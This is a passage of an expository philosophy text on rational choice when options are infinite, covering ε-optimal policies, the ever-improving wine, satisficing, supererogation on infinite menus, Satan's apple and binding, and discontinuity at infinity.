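Gambling problems may also have no optimal strategy, as noted in LibreTexts' *Optimal Strategies*, a textbook page about a gambler trying to reach a target fortune. Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage developed a general theory of such problems in their book *How to Gamble If You Must*. They described what makes a strategy optimal but did not consider what makes one ε-optimal. Sudderth (1972) gave necessary and sufficient conditions for ε-optimality in *On the Dubins and Savage Characterization of Optimal Strategies*.

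Coming within ε on every single occasion is not enough if the losses add up. Suppose an agent has to play Heaven or Hell every day for ever, and each day it either survives or goes to Hell for good. If it names 100 every day, it has a 99% chance of surviving the first day, a 37% chance of surviving 100 days and almost no chance of surviving 1,000. Any other fixed number also leads to Hell eventually, with probability 1. But the agent can name 200 on the first day, 400 on the second, 800 on the third, and so on. Its total risk is then at most

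1/200 + 1/400 + 1/800 + … = 1/100

This policy gives it at least a 99% chance of never going to Hell, so it is ε-optimal for ε = 0.01.

The agent needs to know what day it is to follow this policy. A policy that always makes the same choice in the same situation, whatever the date, is called stationary. Some gambling problems with finitely many possible situations, or states, have no good stationary strategies. But Hill (1979) proved that every gambling problem with finitely many states has, like this example, ε-optimal strategies that depend only on the current state and the time. Such strategies can also use the number of times the gambler has been in the current state instead of the time.

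Similar questions arise for Markov decision processes, in which an agent makes a series of choices, and each choice, together with chance, determines its reward and next state. The statistician David Blackwell studied the case where rewards are never negative. According to *Positive Dynamic Programming* (Peerzada, 2024), he showed that if the best obtainable returns are bounded, some stationary plan is nearly optimal in a weak sense. He also gave an example where no plan meets a stricter standard.

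*On a problem of D. Blackwell from the theory of dynamic programming* (Frid, 1970) uses a proportional margin instead. For any fraction λ below 1, such as 0.99, some stationary policy earns at least λ times the supremum from almost every starting state, provided the supremum is finite. A proportional margin makes sense only if utility has a natural zero, which here is earning no reward. It would not help in the uncapped game, because 99% of infinity is still infinity.

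When there are too many states to list, even in an endless list, there may also be no single policy that combines the agent's nearly best choices in each state. Shreve and Bertsekas report that this can happen if policies must be Borel measurable functions, the kind probability theory ordinarily uses. They show that allowing a somewhat wider class of functions removes the difficulty.

### Whether it is the uncapped game relabelled

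One commenter on Armstrong's post argued that his bounded game was equivalent to the unbounded one. The commenter wrote r as 1/s, so that the agent names s instead of r, and then multiplied the utility of 1 − r by s/(1 − r). An agent that names s then gets a utility of s, as in the unbounded game. The commenter considered both steps valid.

Writing r as 1/s is harmless because it only renames the options. The multiplication does more than change the scale of utility, because a change of scale must use the same multiplier for every option, and here the multiplier is about 101 if the agent names 100 and about 1,001 if the agent names 1,000. Armstrong's game and casebash's do differ only in scale. Multiplying 1 − r by 100 gives 100 − 100r, which takes every value below 100 as r takes every value above 0.

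The objection is right about the order of the options. A larger s is better in both games, and the argument that no agent is the most rational uses only that order. But utilities also determine how an agent chooses between gambles. Suppose an agent can take the prize for naming 100 or flip a fair coin to get the prize for naming either 10 or 1,000. With the uncapped utilities, the coin flip is worth 505 and the sure prize 100, so the agent should flip the coin. With Armstrong's utilities, the prizes for naming 10, 100 and 1,000 are worth 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999. The coin flip is worth 0.9495, less than the sure prize, so the agent should take the sure prize.

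The two sets of utilities therefore describe different preferences, and only Armstrong's utilities limit how much the agent can lose by stopping. An agent that names 100 could have gained less than 0.01 in utility by naming a larger number.

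## When to open a wine that always improves

An agent that names a number decides once and collects its prize, but in a problem the philosopher John Pollock described in 1983, the agent can put off the decision every day. Fine wine normally improves for a while and then goes bad, but EverBetter Wine improves forever. Pollock asked when we should drink a bottle of it. Futility Closet, a website of curiosities, reprints his question in *Alcohol Problem* (2013).

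A mortal owner has a best time to open the wine. Suppose it is worth n units of utility on day n, and its owner has a 1% chance of dying each day. A plan to open it on day n then has an expected utility of n × 0.99ⁿ, which peaks at about 36.6 on days 99 and 100. The same days are best for an owner who will live forever but values a pleasure 1% less for each day of delay. The puzzle therefore arises only for an owner who is both immortal and patient. She gains from every further day of waiting, so no day is best, yet never opening the bottle is worse than opening it on any day.

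Each day she can either open the bottle or wait. Waiting looks better, because she can open the bottle tomorrow, when the wine will have improved. But if she follows this reasoning every day, she never drinks the wine. To drink it, she must one day open the bottle even though she has the same reason to wait that she acted on every day before.

In 1995 Bruce Landesman posed a similar problem about a charitable trust that would do more good if its trustees spent the money later. Suppose a trust has $1 million and earns 5% a year, and an operation always costs $1,000. The trustees can pay for 1,000 operations now, 2,079 in fifteen years or 11,467 in fifty. Real trustees have reasons not to wait, since investments fail and the price of help may rise, but we can assume that waiting is better despite these risks. The trustees' question is also a moral one, because a patient who goes without an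 operation this year gains nothing when the trust later pays for someone else's, whereas the wine's owner gets a better wine in return for waiting.

One view is that opening the wine is irrational on every date, and another is that every date is rationally permissible. It could also be permissible to open the wine once it is good enough, or on any day when there is a reason to stop waiting.

### Whether every choice is irrational

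We can state the demand to do one's best as either of two rules:

- Take the best option if there is one.
- Never take an option if you know that a better one is available.

The rule about taking the best option and the rule against taking a worse one allow the same choices on a finite menu where the agent can compare all the options. But whatever the wine's owner does, she breaks the second rule, because another option is always better. She doesn't break the first, since there is no best option to take. The optimising view described in *Optimization and Beyond* is the more lenient one because it requires agents to choose the best alternative when one is defined.

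Michael Slote argued in 1989 that there can be rational dilemmas, situations in which every available choice is irrational. One can argue that the wine's owner is in one. If she opens the bottle on day 1,000, she knows that she could have waited until day 1,001 and that the better wine would have made up for the wait. We would ordinarily call such a choice irrational. The same objection applies to every other day, and it is hard to see why that would make any of the choices less irrational.

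An obvious objection is that rationality cannot require the impossible. A defender of dilemmas can reply that the owner could have avoided each particular mistake, since she could have waited instead of opening the bottle on day 1,000, but she could not have avoided making some mistake. Similarly, someone who has promised to be in two places at noon can keep either promise but not both. That person got into trouble by promising too much, whereas the wine's owner may have done nothing wrong to end up in her position, so it is harder to blame the owner for the result.

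The view also needs more detail before it can help her. If all we can say is that every date is irrational, she has no reason to prefer day 1,000 to day 1. A defender can add that day 1 is more irrational, which seems right, but then she will want the least irrational date, which doesn't exist either.

### Whether every choice is permissible

If the only rule is to take the best option when there is one, the owner can open the bottle on any day, and the trustees can spend the money this afternoon, without breaking it. This view has the advantage that nobody is at fault for failing to do the impossible. It also fits a common reaction to the number game, that a perfectly rational player will just pick a number.

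A duty to pick the best option permits too much when no option is best. In *Infinite Options, Intransitive Value, and Supererogation*, Muñoz discusses the Deontic Dial, a case he credits to Blake Barley. An agent can set the dial to any number from 0 to 1. Setting it to exactly 0 or exactly 1 causes disaster, and in between, a higher setting is always better. Since there is no best setting, the duty does not rule out even the two disastrous ones.

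We could add a rule against choosing the worst option on the menu. That rules out the dial's two disasters, but in the number game it excludes only 1, so a player may still name 2 when they could have named a billion. If we keep applying the rule to the remaining numbers, it excludes 2, then 3, and eventually every number.

The result is worse when other people bear the loss. Muñoz also mentions a case that Christoph Fehige published in 1994, long before the LessWrong games, in which John names a number n and thereby relieves n people of starvation. If every choice is permissible, John may name 1. casebash makes a similar point in *Consequences of the Non-Existence of Perfect Theoretical Rationality*, with the version of the game in which the number named is an amount of suffering to relieve. The player names an enormous number, and the host then takes it to a planet of torture victims whom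 it would have saved by adding another million. casebash doubts that this counts as winning, since nothing in the rules stopped the player from saving them. (casebash does not accept that failing to name the larger number is as bad as torturing the victims oneself, and suspects that cases like this one tell against treating acts and omissions alike.)

The example shows that the loss matters, but does not by itself show that the player did wrong. Whatever number the player named, the host could have found another planet just beyond it. The same complaint applies to a player that named a googolplex and a player that named 1, though most of us would want to treat them differently.

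### Stopping when the result is good enough

Satisficing means choosing an option that is good enough even though a better one may be available. *We Are Optimizers* takes an example from Slote about selling a house, in which an optimiser selects the best possible price, while a satisficer stops searching when a price is good enough. In *Acting and satisficing*, Tenenbaum describes buying a pair of shoes at the second shop he visits. A friend tells him that Toronto has dozens more shoe shops, that one very probably sells a nicer and cheaper pair, and that he still has time to return his. He answers that the shoes are good enough and keeps them.

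Such a person is often still optimising. If he values a free afternoon more than the likely improvement in his shoes, stopping is his best option. Genuine satisficing means stopping even though going on would be better all things considered, and philosophers dispute whether that is ever rational. *We Are Optimizers* is sceptical and proposes an undemanding kind of optimising instead. But the immortal with the wine has no search costs to save and no best date to find, so even undemanding optimising can't help her decide when to open it. Satisficing is therefore easier to defend in her case than in the shoe shopper's.

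In his encyclopedia entry *Infinity in ethics*, Vallentyne (2001) draws that conclusion for morality. He holds that when there are infinitely many options and none is best, morality can require at most that we almost maximise or, more weakly, that we do enough. Almost maximising means choosing an ε-optimal option, which is possible only if the supremum is finite. If the wine gets better without limit, we can meet only the weaker requirement to do enough.

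casebash argues that no fixed number of utility points is enough. Suppose a player will settle for 999 but loses a million utility before the game begins. It names 999 and finishes at −999,001, a horrible outcome that it could easily have avoided. Moving the arbitrary zero of the utility scale creates the same problem without any loss, so a threshold of 999 means nothing until we know what the numbers stand for.

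This defeats a threshold that is only a number. A satisficer can instead choose an outcome as her threshold, such as a wine as good as any she has ever drunk, or enough money in the trust to treat everyone now on the waiting list. If we change the scale, the utility of that outcome changes with it, and the same dates remain good enough. Such a threshold also accounts for earlier losses. A player satisfied with finishing 1,000 ahead of where it began must name 1,000 plus whatever it paid to play. This price-adding rule looked odd in the number game, but it is sensible for a satisficer who cares about where she ends up.

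casebash's other complaint is harder to answer. There is no objective line above which a number is "reasonably large", so whether an agent counts as perfectly rational would depend on somebody's opinion, and the idea of perfect rationality was supposed to get away from that. A vague line can still separate clear cases, of course. We can't say exactly how many operations would be enough for the trustees, but one is too few if they could pay for thousands. And since utilities already depend on what the agent happens to want, it may be no scandal if the threshold does too.

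The satisficer's threshold isn't part of what the agent wants, as her utilities represent it. When a commenter suggested that a player might want only a million utility, casebash replied that utility measures what an agent wants, so an agent always wants more of it. If the wine's owner didn't care about any improvement after day 1,000, her utility would stop rising there, and day 1,000 would be a best day to open the bottle. But on the endless menu, she does still care about later improvements. So a satisficer needs a reason other than the strength of her preferences to call day 1,000 good enough, and it isn't obvious what that reason could be.

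### A reason to stop on a particular day

The owner might have a reason to open the bottle on a particular day. Suppose her daughter marries on day 1,000. If drinking the wine at the wedding would be better than drinking it on any later day, the menu has a best option and the puzzle disappears. But suppose the wedding adds a smaller bonus, so that the wine is worth 5,000 that day and n on any other day n. Drinking it at the wedding is then better than drinking it on any of the next 3,999 days, but waiting until day 5,001 would be better still.

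The wedding bonus seems to make a difference. If the owner opens the bottle on day 1,000, waiting another day, week or year would have been worse, so the usual objection that one more day would have been better doesn't apply. She would have to wait about eleven years to do better. She can also explain why she opened the bottle when she did, which she couldn't have done on an ordinary day. But an immortal who loses nothing by waiting has no good reason to reject a plan because it takes eleven years, so the bonus doesn't justify opening the bottle at the wedding rather than much later.

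Without an occasion of this sort, her only reasons are that the wine is very good by now and that she has to open it some time. These are reasons to open it on day 1,000, but not to choose day 1,000 over day 1,001, when the wine will be slightly better and she will still have to open it some time. Whether she acts rationally depends on which kind of reason she needs. If she needs a reason that favours her choice over every alternative, nobody in her position could have one. If she needs only a sufficient reason for her choice, she has one, but we then have to explain why it wasn't sufficient on day 1 that the wine was drinkable and she had to open it some time. A satisficer faces nearly the same problem in saying how good is good enough.

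### Allowing 999 on one menu and forbidding it on another

casebash has a further argument against anyone who lets the player stop at 999. Offered a choice between 999 and a million, an agent that took 999 would be quite irrational. Yet once we add infinitely many more options, the same agent with the same 999 is supposed to be rational.

This reversal violates contraction consistency, a principle in economics which requires that an option acceptable on a large menu stay acceptable on any smaller menu that still contains it. For example, if the best runner in the country lives in Leeds, she is also the best runner in Leeds. We are supposing that 999 is acceptable on the endless menu, but it is unacceptable when the menu shrinks to 999 and a million.

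The clash does not depend on 999. These three statements cannot all be true:

1. On every menu, the agent may choose at least one of the options.
2. If an agent may choose an option from a large menu, it may also choose it from a smaller one that contains it.
3. If there are only two options and one is better, the agent may not choose the worse one.

By statement 1, the agent may choose some number x from the endless menu. If the menu shrinks to x and x + 1, the agent may still choose x by statement 2, but may not by statement 3. Each answer to the wine problem therefore has to reject one of the statements.

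| Answer | Statement it rejects |
|---|---|
| Every choice is irrational | 1 |
| Every choice is permissible if none is best | 2 |
| Good enough will do, but only if none is best | 2 |
| Good enough will do on every menu | 3 |
| A choice is permissible if there is a reason to stop there | 2, or 3 if the reason also justifies taking the worse of two options |

Vallentyne and Rubio (2019) report in *Infinity in ethics*, a revised version of the 2001 entry, that this sort of conflict is a common theme when there are infinitely many options. Plausible decision rules such as maximising then conflict with other plausible principles. Vallentyne and Rubio mainly introduce the puzzles and do not discuss most of the possible solutions.

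Rejecting statement 3 permits implausible choices. A satisficer who applies one threshold everywhere does obey contraction consistency, because an option that is good enough on the endless menu is still good enough on a short one. But she may then take 999 when a million is also available. It is much stranger for a house seller to sign the lower of two offers that differ only in price than to accept a good offer when a better one might arrive next month.

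So most people who want to let the player stop will reject contraction consistency, and they can give a reasonable explanation. The principle is clearly right if "acceptable" means "best", as in the case of the runner. But nobody claims that 999 is best on the endless menu. It is acceptable there because every option has a better alternative. On the menu of 999 and a million, only 999 does, and the agent can simply take the million, so 999 is no longer acceptable.

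Defenders of the reversal sometimes point to more familiar exceptions, such as a polite guest who will take an apple from a bowl of two but not the last one. That comparison is weak because taking the last apple leaves the other guests with none, whereas 999 gives the agent the same utility on either menu.

The better explanation also has a drawback. Suppose an agent will take 999 from the endless menu, and the host offers to remove everything except 999 and a million for a fee of 1,000. The agent should accept, since it will then take the million and finish with 999,000. But it has paid to lose options, even though the million was on the menu from the beginning. We can accept that the agent was allowed to choose 999 and still think it would have done better to choose the million. This suggests that we need to treat what is permissible separately from what is better.

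### Doing more than duty requires

Moral philosophers already separate them. An act is supererogatory if it is good but goes beyond what duty requires, like giving a kidney to a stranger. If John may name any number, then naming a thousand rather than one seems to be an act of this kind. Muñoz, who is concerned only with moral duty, shows that infinite menus cause trouble for two standard definitions:

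- A supererogatory act is permissible and better than some permissible alternative.
- A supererogatory act is permissible and incompatible with the moral minimum, which is roughly the least good that one may permissibly do.

Both definitions give the right answer for the kidney. Keeping it is permissible and is the minimum. Giving it away is better, and a person can't do both. The definitions also agree about John if he may name any whole number from 1 upwards, because 1 is then the minimum and every other number exceeds it.

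They disagree when there is no worst permissible option. Muñoz imagines a Tradeoff Dial that you can set to any number above 0, up to and including 1. If you set it to x, you suffer x days of serious pain, and an innocent stranger called Ingrid is spared 2x days of even worse pain. You have a right not to suffer, so every setting is permissible. The best setting for Ingrid is 1, but there is no lowest setting, because for any number above 0 there is a smaller one that is also above 0.

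Muñoz thinks every setting is supererogatory, because each does more for Ingrid, at a greater sacrifice, than infinitely many lower settings you were free to choose. The definition that refers to a better act gives this result, but the definition that refers to the minimum does not, because there is no least good permissible setting for an act to be incompatible with. Describing the minimum more generally, as setting the dial somewhere above 0, doesn't help, because every permissible setting is a way of doing that and so none goes beyond it.

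Muñoz admits it is odd that, on his view, someone who turns the dial down from 0.5 to 0.00000001, hoping to be more selfish, still does more than duty requires. She cannot avoid doing so, which makes it hard to give her credit, and Muñoz leaves open whether she deserves any.

The definition that works for the dial fails if the options form a cycle. Suppose you must give $20 to one of 26 charities, where A is better than B, B is better than C, and so on down to Z, but Z is better than A. Each charity is better than some permissible alternative, so each gift would count as supererogatory, even though someone who kept switching to a better charity would end up back where she started. Muñoz doubts that such cycles are possible but wants a definition that could handle them. He tentatively suggests that a supererogatory act must be permissible, must be better than some permissible act B, and must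 compare at least as well as B does with every other option. A setting of 0.6 on the dial passes because it is better than 0.5 and every setting that 0.5 is better than, and any setting better than 0.6 is also better than 0.5.

In *Can a single account of supererogation handle both finite and infinite cases?*, Holly Smith (2023) objects that this account shows which acts go beyond duty but not how far beyond it they go. She wants an account that also ranks such acts, including acts by different people. For example, a soldier who dies saving a comrade does something more supererogatory than one who loses an arm saving a comrade, and the United States military gives different medals for different degrees of valour.

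Smith's own account scores an act by the good it does minus the good done by the least valuable permissible alternative, plus its cost to the agent minus the cost of the least costly permissible alternative. (Strictly, she first converts good and cost to a common statistical scale.) Suppose a day of your pain costs you 10 and sparing Ingrid a day of hers is worth 20, so a setting of x costs 10x and does 40x of good. If the lowest setting is 0.1, which costs 1 and does 4 of good, then a setting of 0.5 scores (20 − 4) + (5 − 1) = 20, and a setting of 1 scores (40 − 4) + (10 − 1) = 45.

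Muñoz's dial has no lowest setting, so there is nothing to subtract. Smith accepts that her account then counts no setting as supererogatory and ranks none above another, although a setting of 1 is plainly a greater sacrifice for you than 0.5 and does more for Ingrid. Subtracting the greatest lower bound instead, which is 0 for both good and cost, might help. It would give 0.5 a score of 25 and 1 a score of 50. But this would not work on a menu whose permissible options got worse without limit, because that menu would have no finite lower bound.

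Smith's definition also requires a supererogatory act to involve some sacrifice by the agent. If Tina can save Tom's life just by pushing a button, pushing it is morally good but hardly supererogatory. By that standard, John does better by naming 1,000 rather than 1, but he does not go beyond duty, because naming a larger number requires no sacrifice. The same is true of trustees who lose nothing by waiting. If we think John did wrong to name 1, surely part of the reason is that he could easily have named a larger number.

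Muñoz's definition correctly picks out the settings of the dial, and Smith finds it persuasive for menus like that one. She objects that it cannot always rank the acts of two people who face different choices, such as one who risks burning her hands to save a child from a fire and one who risks her life to do so. This problem arises with both finite and infinite menus. She concludes that we still lack a satisfactory account for infinite menus and may have to accept one definition of supererogation for finite menus and another for infinite ones.

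## Days in Hell and Satan's apple

The immortal owner of EverBetter Wine misses a pleasure if she never opens the bottle, but she comes to no harm. Armstrong's post on the number game opens with a puzzle that has a worse outcome, in which someone who always waits one more day suffers for ever. A woman dies and is about to spend eternity in Purgatory, which is exactly midway between Heaven and Hell. God offers her two days in Heaven before Purgatory if she first spends a day in Hell. She accepts. At the end of that day, God offers her two more days in Heaven for one more day in Hell, and he repeats the offer every evening until she refuses.

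Let a day in Hell count −1, a day in Heaven +1 and a day in Purgatory 0. If she leaves Hell after n days, her total is −n + 2n = n.

| When she leaves Hell | Days in Hell | Days in Heaven | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses the first offer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After 1 day | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| After 10 days | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| After 1,000 days | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Never | Endless | 0 | −1 a day without end |

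Leaving tomorrow is always better than leaving tonight, because each extra day she stays adds to her time in Heaven. But if she acts on that comparison every night, she never leaves and never gets to Heaven. She would have done better to refuse the first offer.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, discuss a version of this puzzle that they call "Trumped". They think the mistake is to accept each offer without considering which later offers one will accept. Suppose the woman has spent 10 days in Hell and will accept every future offer. If she stays tonight, she gives up 20 days in Heaven and gets an eternity in Hell, so she should leave. Leaving tomorrow would be better still, but that is irrelevant because she isn't going to leave tomorrow.

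This explains her mistake but not when she should leave. Suppose she can foresee her later choices. If she will leave on some later night, she should stay tonight, because she will gain at least 1 by staying. If she will never leave later, she should leave tonight. So leaving on night 10 is right only if she would otherwise stay for ever. But then she would have the same reason to leave on night 11, and if she would leave on night 11, she should stay on night 10. Staying every night is also wrong, because she should then have left on the first. Whatever she does, on some night she chooses wrongly, given her later choices.

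### Waiting when only stopping pays

The stakes needn't be unlimited. Suppose an agent can stop after any positive whole number of seconds t, and receives a utility of 1 − 1/t if it stops and 0 if it never does. These utilities are the same as those for naming t in the game of Heaven or Hell. Stopping later is always better, but never stopping is as bad as stopping after one second.

An agent that is unsure it will stop later has a reason to stop now. At t = 100, stopping gives it 0.99, and continuing can add less than 0.01. If there is a 1% chance that it will then continue forever, continuing is worth less than 0.99, so stopping is better. In general, a 1/t chance of never stopping is enough reason to stop at t. An agent that is certain it will stop later doesn't have this reason.

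Some commenters on *The Number Choosing Game* thought the right answer was to go on for ever. OrphanWilde argued that if speaking has no downside, and the speaker never gets bored or has anything better to do, it never makes sense to stop, so the speaker should say 9 for ever. OrphanWilde accepted that this was bizarre but thought that rational behaviour would be bizarre in such a bizarre universe. An anonymous commenter compared a speaker that stops at time 100 with one that carries on. Time never ends in the game, so the second speaker never loses. It can also overtake any speaker that has stopped, by going a little further and then stopping too.

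casebash replied that the speaker gets its utility only when it stops. Slider, another commenter, added that carrying on is an improvement only if the speaker does stop at some time. Slider compared the endless speaker to a wheat dealer who wants wine but must hand over his wheat licence to buy any. Since he could always earn more by dealing in wheat, he never buys wine, and so he never has any.

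This judgement relies only on the speaker's own preferences, though the anonymous commenter called it an outside judgement on the speaker. Utility ranks whole outcomes, and the speaker prefers saying 10 and receiving 10 to speaking for ever and receiving nothing, even if there is no moment at which it can look back and regret its choice. For every stopping time there is a better one, but it doesn't follow that never stopping is better still.

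Waiting forever can be a good strategy when someone else may stop first. In the Unlimited Swap game, which casebash describes in *The Number Choosing Game*, one player has an item worth 1 and the other has an item worth 2. The player with the worse item can keep it, which ends the game, or swap, in which case the other player faces the same choice. A player who always swaps gets the item worth 2 if the opponent eventually stops swapping, but two players who always swap never finish and get nothing. casebash suspects that a good strategy would have some chance of swapping forever and some chance of giving in after a very large number of swaps. A larger number would always be better, so this game has no best strategy of that kind either.

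### The apple

The woman in Hell went wrong by ignoring her later choices. Arntzenius and colleagues devised a harder puzzle for an agent who does take them into account. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and Eve may take any of them. She can take any finite number without penalty. If she takes infinitely many, she still gets to eat them but has to leave the Garden of Eden. She wants above all to stay in the Garden, and after that to eat as much apple as possible.

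*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) assigns utilities to the outcomes. Piece 1 is half the apple and has a utility of 1/2, piece 2 is a quarter and has a utility of 1/4, and so on. Expulsion has a utility of −10. Taking only the first n pieces is therefore worth 1 − 1/2ⁿ, and taking them all is worth 1 − 10 = −9.

Satan advises Eve to think about one piece at a time, beginning with piece 1.

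| Other pieces she takes | If she refuses piece 1 | If she takes piece 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.5 |
| Pieces 2 and 3 | 0.375 | 0.875 |
| Every piece from 2 onwards | −9.5 | −9 |

Taking piece 1 makes Eve better off by 1/2, whatever else she takes. Taking it never gets her expelled, because adding one piece to a finite collection leaves it finite. So taking the piece dominates refusing it. The same reasoning applies to piece 2, which makes her better off by 1/4, and to every other piece, so Eve takes them all and has to leave the Garden.

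If Eve has to make a single decision about the whole apple, Arntzenius and colleagues think it is clear where Satan's argument fails. They compare her with someone choosing an outfit, whose green trousers go better than any others with whatever else she might wear. If she has finitely many outfits, she should wear the green trousers, because one outfit must be best, and if it didn't include them, changing into them would improve it. This proof relies on there being a best outfit, but Eve has no best set of pieces. Taking nothing is better than taking infinitely many, and any finite set would be better with one more. They conclude that in infinite cases, rationality does not require an agent to choose its dominant options. It is hard to disagree, because otherwise rationality would require Eve to accept −9 when she could have had 0.

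The example also affects how we rank agents. The ranking compares agents that choose alike in every decision problem except one. If each piece of apple were a separate problem, an agent that took every piece would choose better in every problem but do worse overall than an agent that took nothing. We therefore have to treat the whole apple as one problem and compare complete patterns of choice.

### Binding

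Eve's position is worse if she has to decide about the pieces one after another. In Meacham's version, Satan offers her the first piece after a minute, the second 30 seconds later, the third 15 seconds after that, and so on, so she decides about all of them within two minutes.

What she should do now depends on how each choice affects the later ones. If she is confident that taking piece 1 would lead her to take all the others, and that refusing it would lead her to refuse them, she should refuse it. If she can bind herself, she can commit to taking only the first million pieces and stay in the Garden. An ordinary resolution to stop at a million won't help, because she can break it. When she is offered piece 1,000,001, taking it will make her slightly better off and will not by itself get her expelled.

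Arntzenius and colleagues accept that if Eve cannot bind herself, and is always sure that her present choice won't influence her later ones, rationality requires her to take every piece. To make this uncomfortable conclusion easier to accept, they replace her with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each of whom decides about one piece and cares only about Eve. Adviser 37 knows he cannot influence the others. Whatever they decide, Eve will be better off with piece 37, so he should advise her to take it. The other advisers should do the same for their pieces, and the combined result is that Eve is expelled.

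An adviser who thinks that the others reason as he does might refuse his piece because his refusal would be evidence that they will refuse theirs. This is a reason to refuse under evidential decision theory, where the value of an act depends on what it indicates as well as what it causes. Arntzenius and colleagues reject this reasoning because they favour causal decision theory, where only what the act causes matters. Meacham avoids this disagreement by assuming that Eve doesn't treat her choice about one piece as evidence about her choices on the others. Under both theories, she should then take every piece.

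Arntzenius and colleagues hold that Eve suffers because she cannot bind herself, not because she is irrational. Philosophers already knew that binding can help someone like Ulysses, who expected the Sirens' song to distort his values. Eve needs to bind herself even though her values never change and she stays rational throughout.

The binding also has to be extremely reliable, as Jamie Dreier pointed out. Suppose that after Eve commits herself to stopping, she still has a one in ten million chance of taking each further piece, independently of the others. With infinitely many pieces to come, she is practically certain to take infinitely many. She would be safe if the chance of a lapse halved with each piece, because she could then expect only a finite number of lapses.

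The claim that Eve makes no mistake also depends on the assumption that a series of choices cannot be irrational if each choice in it is rational. Arntzenius and colleagues defend this by arguing that people face one decision at a time, so they would have no motive to follow a rule about whole series. They apply the assumption to Fred, who has to say "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions and wins a large prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he is indifferent each time. He says "0" every time and wins nothing. They consider him irrational if he could have formed an intention at the start that would have made him more likely to say "1" and did not. If he lacked that ability, they find no fault in any of his decisions. Some philosophers would call his choices irrational as a series, understandably, since he could have won by saying "1" every time.

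### Infinite Dutch books

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent would accept one by one, but which together guarantee a loss. Arntzenius and colleagues argue that willingness to accept an infinite Dutch book is not a sign of irrationality, although philosophers often treat willingness to accept any Dutch book that way. The usual argument for irrationality assumes that anyone who judges each bet favourable is committed to judging the whole package favourable. But Eve correctly judges each piece of apple worth taking, whichever other pieces she takes, and the whole apple is still a terrible package. If infinitely many good deals can make a bad package when no chance is involved, we should expect that infinitely many good bets can too.

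In one example, God is about to pick one of infinitely many planets, and the archangel Gabriel thinks every planet equally likely, so each has a probability smaller than any positive real number. Satan offers Gabriel a bet on each planet. On planet n, Gabriel pays $2 if God picks it and receives $1/2ⁿ if God doesn't. Each bet looks favourable, because the gain is finite and almost certain. But if Gabriel accepts them all, he loses more than $1 whichever planet God picks. If God picks planet 3, for example, Gabriel pays $2 and receives 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 7/8 of a dollar, a loss of $1.125.

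Arntzenius and colleagues conclude only that Gabriel shouldn't accept all the bets at once, though one could also conclude that his probabilities are irrational. He does well to accept any finite number, and the more the better. They give a similar answer to a Dutch book that Vann McGee devised against agents with unbounded utility, so they see no need to require rational agents to have bounded utility.

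### Whether the inability to bind is an excuse

Meacham objects to how Arntzenius and colleagues use binding. He thinks they rely on what he calls the Binding Principle, and reports that they confirmed this in correspondence. According to this principle, a counterintuitive result does not count against a theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves.

Meacham compares this with a defence of causal decision theory in a case called Death in Damascus. A man must go to Damascus or Aleppo. Death, who is very good at predicting people, has already decided where to wait for him. As soon as the man settles on one city, he has reason to think that Death is there, and causal decision theory favours the other. Some defenders of the theory reply that he could choose by tossing a coin. But if Death can't predict the coin, the man's chance of surviving rises from almost none to 50%. That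 is a different situation, and we can't judge the theory's advice in the original one by what he should do in this one. Meacham argues that it likewise doesn't help Eve to hear that she would be fine if she could bind herself.

Meacham grants that a disaster would not count against causal decision theory if no theory could avoid it without binding. But some can. He describes one that he calls cohesive decision theory. It evaluates complete strategies, which specify what to do in every possible decision problem, using the agent's initial beliefs and utilities:

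CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w : S) · iu(w)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes w. Here ic(w : S) is the agent's initial probability for w if she follows strategy S, and iu(w) is the initial utility of w. At each decision, the agent follows the strategy with the highest score. In effect, she does what she would have committed herself to do, even if she cannot make binding commitments.

In Eve's case no strategy has the highest score, because taking one more piece is always better. Meacham allows any option within a tiny margin of the supremum in such cases. If the margin is 0.001, Eve may follow the strategy of taking the first 10 pieces, which falls 1/1,024 short, or the first 20, or the first 1,000. When piece 11 arrives, she can take it by switching to the 20-piece strategy, and when piece 21 arrives, she can switch to the 1,000-piece strategy. If she keeps switching, she can take every piece without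 ever making a choice that the theory forbids. Meacham accepts that cohesive decision theory permits Eve to stop but does not require it. He says that the theories of Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen require her to stop if she has planned to.

Following cohesive decision theory can also lead to bad choices. Meacham mentions an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of her local bar but expects to drink if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so under the theory she should go.

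Still, he makes a good case that Eve's disaster counts against causal decision theory. Even by that theory's own standard, she would do better to follow some other rule, such as one that made her stop after 100 pieces. But once she has taken those 100, it is harder to say why she should stop. If she refuses piece 101, she gets a little less apple, and if refusing has no influence on her later choices, it doesn't help keep her in the Garden. Anyone who thinks she should refuse has to explain why her earlier plan gives her a reason to.

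### Discontinuity at infinity

Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, call the pattern behind such cases discontinuity at infinity. A series of choices approaches a limit choice, but the limit choice has a much lower utility than the one that the series approaches. In symbols, the choices A₁, A₂, A₃, … approach A, but

lim U(Aₙ) > U(A)

Taking the first n pieces approaches taking the whole apple as n grows, because each piece is among the first n once n is large enough. The utilities of these choices approach 1, but taking the whole apple has a utility of −9.

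In Satan's apple, a penalty causes this drop, but the drop can also happen without one. In another puzzle that Arntzenius and colleagues discuss, a bank offers a man roubles numbered 1 to 10 at noon if he burns number 1. At 12:30 it offers him numbers 11 to 20 if he burns the lowest-numbered rouble he has, which is number 2. The offers come faster and faster, with infinitely many before one o'clock, and he accepts them all. After n offers he has 9n roubles, numbered from n + 1 to 10n. At one o'clock he has none, because he burned each rouble number n at the nth offer.

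| Case | After n steps | What the results approach | If the steps never end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days in Hell | n | Infinity | −1 a day without end |
| Stopping problem | 1 − 1/n | 1 | 0 |
| Satan's apple | 1 − 1/2ⁿ | 1 | −9 |
| Burning roubles | 9n roubles | Infinity | No roubles |

Eve's menu is like the one that included 100 but gave nothing for naming it. She can take the whole apple, but her utility drops if she does.

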